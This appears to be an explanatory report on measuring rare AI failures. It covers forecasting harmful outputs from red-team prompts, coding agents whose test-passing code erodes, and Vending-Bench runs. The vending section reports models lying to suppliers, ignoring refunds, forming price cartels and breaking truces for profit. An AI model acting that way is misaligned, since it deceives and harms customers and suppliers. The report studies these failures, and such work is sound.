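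A small test would probably have missed the hack even in a perfect environment. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, the chance that 1,000 conversations contain no case is 0.999648¹⁰⁰⁰, or 70%. By the rule of three, a test needs about 8,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A million conversations would contain about 350 cases.

An agent's environment is even harder to simulate, because what a coding agent does next depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. Developers can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to see whether it does damage, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex.

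To measure realism, the researchers gave a language model one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. At first, the model chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior roughly matched those in the real sessions. This approach might have improved the calculator forecast too, although the researchers tested it only on coding sessions.

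### Failures too rare for a replay

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues had designed the audit to catch any misbehavior that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, a behavior would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The threshold assumes that the audit detects every behavior that appears at least ten times, which they could not prove.

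OpenAI says its simulations can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day, that failure will happen about ten times a day.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast such failures from a test in which none occurs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a reply shows the behavior in question. A test that draws one reply per prompt will usually record a prompt as safe whether p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

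Many prompts that look safe when tested once can still get a harmful reply if they are repeated often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 requests that the models ought to refuse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely reply. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The figures for Qwen2.5 were 1.6% and 64%. The usual test, which checks only the most likely reply, would therefore rate the two models as equally safe, although Llama could eventually give a harmful answer to more of the requests.

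### A straight line through the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score increases with p. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, 0.4 for one half and 4.6 for 99%. The score has no upper limit, so a straight line can keep rising without ever predicting a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

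log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then ask how risky the worst of n prompts will be when the product is in use. Call that score Q, and define it as the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and since log(1/n) = −log n,

−log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b) / a.

The probability for a given Q is p = e^(−e^(−Q)). The 2025 paper prints the formula for Q with a minus sign in front of b, apparently by mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version above.

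For example, suppose a team tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the score by 0.405, which divides −log p by 1.5.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
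|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

Even the riskiest prompt in the test would almost certainly get a safe reply, but the riskiest of a billion prompts would produce the bad behavior nearly half the time. With the misprinted sign, the same line would give the riskiest of 100,000 prompts a 99.6% chance of producing the bad behavior instead of 1.7%.

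The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as floods and market crashes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values has a distribution from one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of S is approximately a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores belong to that family, so Jones and colleagues had to check their forecasts against data.

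Many low-risk prompts can together matter more than the riskiest one. If each of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one gets a bad reply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also used the line to forecast this combined risk and the share of prompts that routinely produce the behavior.

### How well the line predicted

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics, all trying to extract information that a model should withhold. They measured how likely each prompt was to make the tested models give one specific forbidden answer, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast this likelihood for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while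 the log-normal baseline they compared it with fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecasts of the riskiest prompt | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (factor) | about 50 | about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The typical error in the table is a factor of 50, averaged on a logarithmic scale, so the remaining forecasts must have been much further off. Jones and colleagues worry most about underestimates because they falsely reassure developers. An unbiased method would be too low half the time. The line is too low less often than that, so it tends to err on the cautious side.

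The method also worked without hostile prompts. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. They then gave the tested model each set and asked it multiple-choice questions with a bad option, such as seeking more power. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent. These forecasts of the riskiest prompt extended to at most 90,000 prompts, because checking one at the scale of a real product would take millions or billions.

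### A rare kind of prompt that the test lacks

Forecasts for prompts from real users have been less accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

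They split the error into several parts. The first is noise from fitting to a small number of prompts, which usually pushes the forecast up. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated only 34% of the time. The second arises when the true relationship is a curve, and it can push the forecast either way. A third arises when the test happens to miss the kind of prompt that is riskiest. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

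Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately clever attempts to get it, but 0.32% end in text that a computer search optimized to break the model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while 891 prompts in use have about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting the line more carefully cannot help if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Jones and colleagues may have largely avoided this problem because one language model wrote all the prompts on each topic from one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than prompts from real users.

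Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by changing the model. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, measured the forecast's error, and trained the model to reduce it. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. They also let a prompt's score influence training only when that would lower the score, because otherwise the model could become easier to predict by becoming less safe. In an early run without this rule and with a fixed split, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

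Training on a risk score turns the score into another proxy that the model could exploit. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later. To check, the researchers drew 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained version never leaked it. This is encouraging, but the researchers haven't trained any model larger than 8 billion parameters this way.

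### Making rare failures common on purpose

Instead of extrapolating, researchers can make the failure common and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce a less safe version, draw replies from that version, and multiply each harmful reply by

w = (probability of this reply from the original model) / (probability of this reply from the altered model).

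The average of these weights, counting safe replies as zero, estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully. If the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version gives the same replies half the time, each of those replies has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 replies from the altered version would be harmful, so the average would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

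The technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless changes in wording can shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one version of a question may therefore be far too high or too low for another. With estimates for many questions, they could again use extreme value theory to predict the worst case among new questions.

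*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often rare events occur in models that outsiders can reach only through their replies. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, if one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an enormous one, then enormous replies have a probability of 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that have come closest to the rare event. Eshra and colleagues used it to measure runaway and repetitive replies, which raise computing costs, with as few as 200 prompts.

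Their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers by a mathematical rule, so a company shouldn't expect to see the same rates with its users. The results are more useful for comparing models, provided that every model gets prompts from the same source.

### New uses, adaptive users and long conversations

OpenAI's replays and the straight-line forecast both rely on future prompts resembling past ones. Suppose a new version of a chatbot can manage a user's bank account, and such requests make up 1% of its traffic. If it makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 such requests, the overall rate of these mistakes is 10 per 100,000. A replay of last month's conversations would give a rate of zero, because users weren't asking the old version to manage their accounts.

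OpenAI's sample also left out many existing uses, including business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on the models. It contained only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to train on their data. The gap is wider for outsiders who rely on WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in forecasts from those old chats were about 37 times as large for six agent-related behaviors, such as misreporting what a tool returned, as for other behaviors.

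The straight-line forecast is especially sensitive to changes in the mix of prompts because it depends on the most extreme cases. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that even when the KL divergence between the mixes in testing and in use is arbitrarily small, their worst cases can differ by any amount once the number of prompts is large enough.

People also change their behavior in response to the model. A hostile user who gets a refusal tries something else, but Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. Ordinary users learn what a model is good at and bring it more of that work. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most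 recent conversations, and Jones and colleagues propose continually updating the forecast with real prompts after launch.

Harm that builds up over a long conversation is harder to catch with either method. A replay produces one new reply to a conversation the old model conducted, and the grader labels only that reply. If the new model would have flattered the user a little in each of 50 earlier replies, the replay wouldn't show it. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. But its forecast for encouraging emotional reliance, which can develop gradually, was only a third of the observed rate. The simulated environment may be the cause, as it was for calculator hacking.

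An elicitation probability describes a single reply or choice. An agent may make hundreds of choices in one job, each changing the files or accounts it works with next. A coding agent's shortcut may look harmless when graded alone and cause trouble only when later changes build on it.

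## Coding agents whose programs pass tests and become harder to change

Programmers check their work with tests, small programs that compare what the software does with what it should do. Passing the tests is a reasonable proxy for good software, since a program that fails them is usually broken. But a company also wants to be able to change its software next year, and the tests only check what it does today. Suppose a coding agent builds an online shop that passes every test but has the sales tax rate copied into 12 files. When the rate changes, somebody has to find all 12 copies, and customers pay the wrong tax if that person misses one.

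Programmers call this technical debt, because the shortcut saves time once and then adds a little work to every later change. An agent rarely has to do that extra work in testing, because most coding benchmarks give it one task, run the tests and stop.

### Making agents live with their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents by having them repeatedly extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a small program from a specification. At each later one, it receives its previous program and a new specification, and has to add the new features. Every checkpoint starts a fresh conversation, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only by reading the code.

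The specifications describe what the program should do and let the agent decide how to organize the code. They include a few examples, but the agent never sees the test suite. The agent also has to keep building on its own code, even if it is messy, whereas some earlier benchmarks replaced it with a clean program between checkpoints.

One of the problems asks for a tool that searches source code. Its five checkpoints are:

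1. Search Python files for an exact piece of text or a text pattern.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by structure. A pattern such as print(X) should match whatever code stands in the place of X, and if X appears twice, both places must contain the same text.
4. Select pieces of code by more detailed rules, and fix them automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, the easiest solution treats every file as plain text and assumes that it contains Python. The assumption about Python fails at the second checkpoint. The third requires the program to analyze the code's grammar, which differs by language, so searching plain text is no longer enough. An agent that kept the details of each language separate from the start can add Go, Rust and Java without much trouble, while one that scattered them through the program has to rewrite code again. Both designs can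 pass the tests at the first checkpoint.

In one agent's solution, nearly all the decisions ended up in a single function, although a function is supposed to do one job. By the fifth checkpoint it was 117 lines long, with a separate branch for each kind of rule.

### Measuring how a program decays

Orlanski and colleagues call this pattern structural erosion and measure it with a formula. They start from cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which is one plus the number of points where a function can branch. A function with no decisions has a CC of 1, and one with three yes-or-no decisions has a CC of 4. They then give each function f a mass that also reflects its length:

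mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f).

Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in complex functions:

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions).

A program might have ten small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/360, or 56%. An agent then adds a feature that needs ten more units of complexity. If it puts them all in the large function, which grows to 144 lines, that function's mass rises to 360 and erosion rises to 69%. If it instead writes two new functions, each with a CC of 5 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 49%, though both versions could pass the same tests.

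Agents often chose the first option. In a problem called forge, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function with a cyclomatic complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The first version used a standard library to read the options a user types, but the last version read them by hand. It had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, so changing how the program reads options now requires edits in 14 places.

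The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Both measures are proxies too. An agent could lower its erosion score by cutting a long function into arbitrary pieces without making the program easier to understand. The researchers hid the scores from the agents, which removed the incentive to do this.

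### More features, more erosion

The paper covers 15 models. None of them solved a whole problem, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. Each checkpoint's tests include those from all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. The researchers therefore also report results for core tests, which check only the main features in the current specification.

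| Average across agents | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Core pass rate | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate on error handling | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Functions with a CC of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| CC of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |
| Cost per checkpoint, relative to the start | 1 | 2.2 |

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Both measures are proportions, so they don't have to rise just because a larger program naturally has a greater number of complex functions.

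Whether erosion caused the falling pass rates is less clear. Later features may simply be harder, and an agent that crashed partway through a problem scored zero on the rest. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018) and a correlation of 0.167 with the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines predicted cost much better (0.502), presumably because the agent has to read the program before changing it. To separate the effect of erosion from that of harder features, researchers could give agents a clean program at a late checkpoint and see how much better they do.

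Human programmers also write code that decays. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects and found an average erosion of 0.34 and verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Erosion increased in 53% of the human projects that they could follow over time. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps aren't equivalent. Each agent step is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature to a small program, while the human figures compare up to 30 commits (saved changes) sampled from a project's entire history.

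One set of instructions, which told agents to avoid very large functions, long chains of conditions and other common faults, improved the code at first, but with most models quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint. With GPT-5.5, the instructions lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. However, the share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the cost per checkpoint rose by 11%. A team that chose its instructions by test results would therefore have rejected this set, even though it cut erosion by more than half.

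### Scores for newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, has a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes several models released since GPT-5.5. Effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
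| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, but it is only three checkpoints out of 196 ahead of GPT-5.5. Newer models write less repetitive code, and Astra at its highest effort is less verbose than the human average. Erosion hasn't improved in the same way. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it can't show whether the newer models' programs decay more slowly. It also doesn't yet include Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

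At extra high effort, Opus 5.5 wrote code with much less erosion than at medium effort, but it passed slightly fewer checkpoints and cost four times as much. A company that compares only price and test results would therefore choose medium effort and get the messier program. That might be the right choice for a program it will use only once.

### The Cursor study

Real projects last years, far longer than the hours a benchmark problem lasts. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can change many files at once. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's public history.

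Projects may adopt a new tool during a burst of activity, so a before-and-after comparison could credit Cursor with growth that would have happened anyway. The researchers therefore matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that didn't use Cursor, and used these to estimate how each adopter would have developed without it. If an adopter's output rises by 50% while output at similar projects rises by 20%, the estimated gain from Cursor is 25%, because 1.5/1.2 = 1.25.

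In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the period after adoption, lines added were up 29%, warnings from an automated code checker were up 30%, and total code complexity was up 42%. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

Total complexity rises as a program grows, so part of the 42% may just come from the projects having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for size and other differences, Cursor's effect on complexity was about 9%, and it had no clear effect on warnings. On these figures, more complicated code accounts for only a small part of the added burden, and most of it came from the amount of code.

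The researchers also estimated how much complexity slows a project down. In their model, using Cursor multiplies the number of lines added by e^1.044, or 2.84, while multiplying complexity by c multiplies the next month's lines by c^(−0.718). The two effects cancel when

c^0.718 = 2.84, so c = 4.3.

The paper calls this a roughly threefold increase, meaning that complexity rises by about 330%. By the same formula, doubling a program's complexity cuts the next month's output by 39%. The paper gives the drop as 64.5%, but that is how much output would then have to rise to make up the loss.

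A 42% rise in complexity would cut output by only 22%, so it can't explain why such a large gain vanished within two months. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, grew frustrated and stopped using it. As evidence, they found that output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. If they are right, the gain faded more because of how people used the early versions of Cursor than because of technical debt.

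The median project in the study had three contributors. Volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like, while a company can require its engineers to keep using it and may also have reviewers who catch bad code. The data end in August 2025, so they cover much weaker agents than those now in use.

### A company that doubled its output

Hao He also led a study of paid engineers, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which had more favorable results. It followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the program.

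The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels. Other things changed over the same months, so the researchers more cautiously estimate that AI raised each developer's output by about 46%.

The evidence suggests that developers didn't game the public target on any large scale. The simplest way would have been to split one change into several, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Developers' output also rose when they started using AI and changed little when the target was announced. The extra code didn't cause an obvious rise in failures. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly across the company. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a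 bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there.

That is good evidence against the idea that AI was producing a lot of broken code at the company, but much weaker evidence about whether the code was slowly becoming harder to change. Engineers usually revert a change because something has visibly gone wrong. As Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, each change added a requested feature, so it is hard to see which one they would have reverted. A two-week window also misses problems that appear later. If an agent copies the tax rate into 12 files in March and the rate changes the following January, the problem appears ten months later and looks like a new bug.

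If each change made all later ones 0.5% more expensive, nobody would notice the increase in a single pull request. After 200 changes, though, the next one would cost 2.7 times as much as the first, and the revert rate could still be zero. To detect this, a company would have to track the cost of similar changes over time. He et al. found that spending per pull request on one AI tool rose more than tenfold in nine months, but that increase doesn't measure decay, because developers were also giving the tool far more of their work.

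Other figures in the study are consistent with either explanation. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Using AI raised output by 44% in code bases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was too small to distinguish from chance. If code becomes harder for agents to change as it ages, the gains in today's new projects may shrink over time. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may be easier for agents to work with.

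In a controlled trial cited by He and colleagues, developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and the trial found no loss of maintainability. So AI-written code isn't inevitably harder to change, at least when a human works closely with the tool.

### Fewer people reading the code

Human reviewers can notice bad design that tests miss, but they had less time to look for it as output rose. The company with the productivity target achieved the doubling it wanted, but the extra work fell largely on reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers coped by approving more changes without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

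Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be giving code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with visible AI involvement. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes without visible AI use, so the decline isn't limited to AI-written code. Cleaner code could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, since comments fell by more than half on both kinds of changes.

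More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, and He and colleagues caution that their study of the company doesn't measure how much the added code accomplishes. Suppose developers merge twice as many changes as before but release new versions only 25% more often. That is 60% more merged changes per release. The developers may be putting more into each release, or testing and review may be holding them up, so the gap alone wouldn't be a sign of decay. A manager who counted only merged changes would see the same doubling in both cases.

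### When an outage isn't evidence about AI

Slow decay has no single identifiable event, so people may wrongly treat a dramatic failure as proof of it. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and other services began failing around the world, and many customers had no email for about 24 hours. Within about an hour, users had reported problems in 74 countries and territories (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*).

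In its first report on the Microsoft 365 outage, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Microsoft wrote that "a latent defect caused servers to become overwhelmed." The company had begun rolling out the faulty change in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then heavier traffic coincided with reduced server capacity. Price (2026), in *Microsoft reveals hidden bug behind global Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage*, adds that this happened during peak business hours in the United States. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway had stopped responding. Microsoft's tests missed the bug because its labs used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the bug was worse on computers with more processing cores.

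Programmers were writing bugs that appear only under heavy load long before AI agents existed, and Microsoft insists that AI didn't cause this outage, according to the headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft has an interest in saying so. Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage, is also in charge of its Copilot AI products, and the company plans to use more AI agents to diagnose future failures, according to Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*. But that interest isn't evidence that AI caused the outage. Landymore also mentions incidents at Meta and Amazon in which agents did play a part, and those are better cases for studying the risk.

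Even proof that an agent wrote the faulty line would be weak evidence that AI code is less reliable than human code. If AI writes 90% of a company's changes and its code is exactly as reliable as human code, AI will have written about 18 of every 20 changes that cause an outage. If the number were 19, an AI-written change would be about twice as likely as a human one to cause an outage. In a sample of 20 outages, a single outage therefore separates no added risk from double the risk.

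## Simulated businesses in which deception raises profit

When an agent runs a whole business, its owner can judge it by profit. A year's profit includes sales, costs and waste, so it looks like a better proxy than passing tests, but it leaves out any cost that arrives after the year ends. An agent that cheats a customer in March raises that year's profit, and the company may lose customers or face lawsuits or fines much later.

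### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* is a benchmark from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that also lets agents run real shops. An agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. The agent finds wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some wholesalers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

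In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. The agents know their rivals are AI systems but see only human pseudonyms, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. An agent can also report a rival to the management, but every report gets the same automated reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and leads to no action, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

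The balances below are averages from the version without rivals. The last column also covers behavior in the Arena.

| Model | Date | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | $8,018 | Avoided refunds, formed a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused to join cartels |
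| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refunds, joined cartels |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

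Each average comes from only five or six runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 for Opus 5, so the model's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is too small to be meaningful. Opus 5 earned the $11,182 alone, although TechRepublic presents it as the result of a competition. In the Arena in July, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with $3,200.

### What an unpaid refund saves

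Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. It was probably right about the simulation, since Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, but not how the agent has treated earlier customers.

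The gain was also small. The difference between the two models was about $108 a game, or 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance, and GPT-5.6 Sol still won.

Suppose a real customer wants $3 back for a drink that never dropped. Refusing saves $3. If the customer normally buys two drinks a week, at a profit of $1 each, losing them costs $104 over a year. Refusing therefore loses money if it drives away more than about one customer in 35. But an agent that refuses refunds in the last week of the year will record a gain even if every refused customer leaves for good, because each departure costs only $2 before the scoring ends.

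Other costs depend on scale. A customer who paid by card can ask the bank to reverse the charge, which is a nuisance to the owner of one machine. A company that saved $108 on each of 10,000 machines would keep about $1 million a year that it owed its customers, enough to interest class-action lawyers and state attorneys general.

### Invented quotes and price cartels

Lying to suppliers can bring in more than saving on refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda on the sixth day and its supplier refused a discount. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. A machine that sells ten sodas a day would save almost $1,300 a year this way, about 12 times as much as Opus 5 saved on refunds. The new supplier might have agreed to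 $1.00 without the lie.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Some of the misconduct did not involve lying. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw, and Grok 4.7 recorded a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers who had sent them by mistake.

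In the Arena, agents can also agree to stop competing. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its July games. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. An agent that breaks a truce can undercut competitors that are still charging the agreed price.

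On July 25, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, TechFeed reports. Both findings may be correct, since a model can be honest in most situations and still lie when its score depends on haggling.

In the United States, customers who overpaid because of a cartel can sue for three times the overcharge. A cartel that gains exactly what its customers overpay therefore loses money on average if its chance of losing such a suit is above one in three. Prosecutors can also seek fines and prison sentences, but agents in the Arena face no risk of lawsuits or prosecution.

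Vending-Bench therefore measures only the early gain from deception. Judging from real markets, lost customers, lawsuits and fines would probably follow, but the simulation leaves them out, so it can't be used to confirm that they would, or that they would cost more than the deception earned.

### Honest agents that earned more

The most deceptive agent doesn't necessarily win. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so has an interest in the result, but Andon Labs later also wrote that GPT-5.5 behaved well. In June, Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena games but finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable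 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

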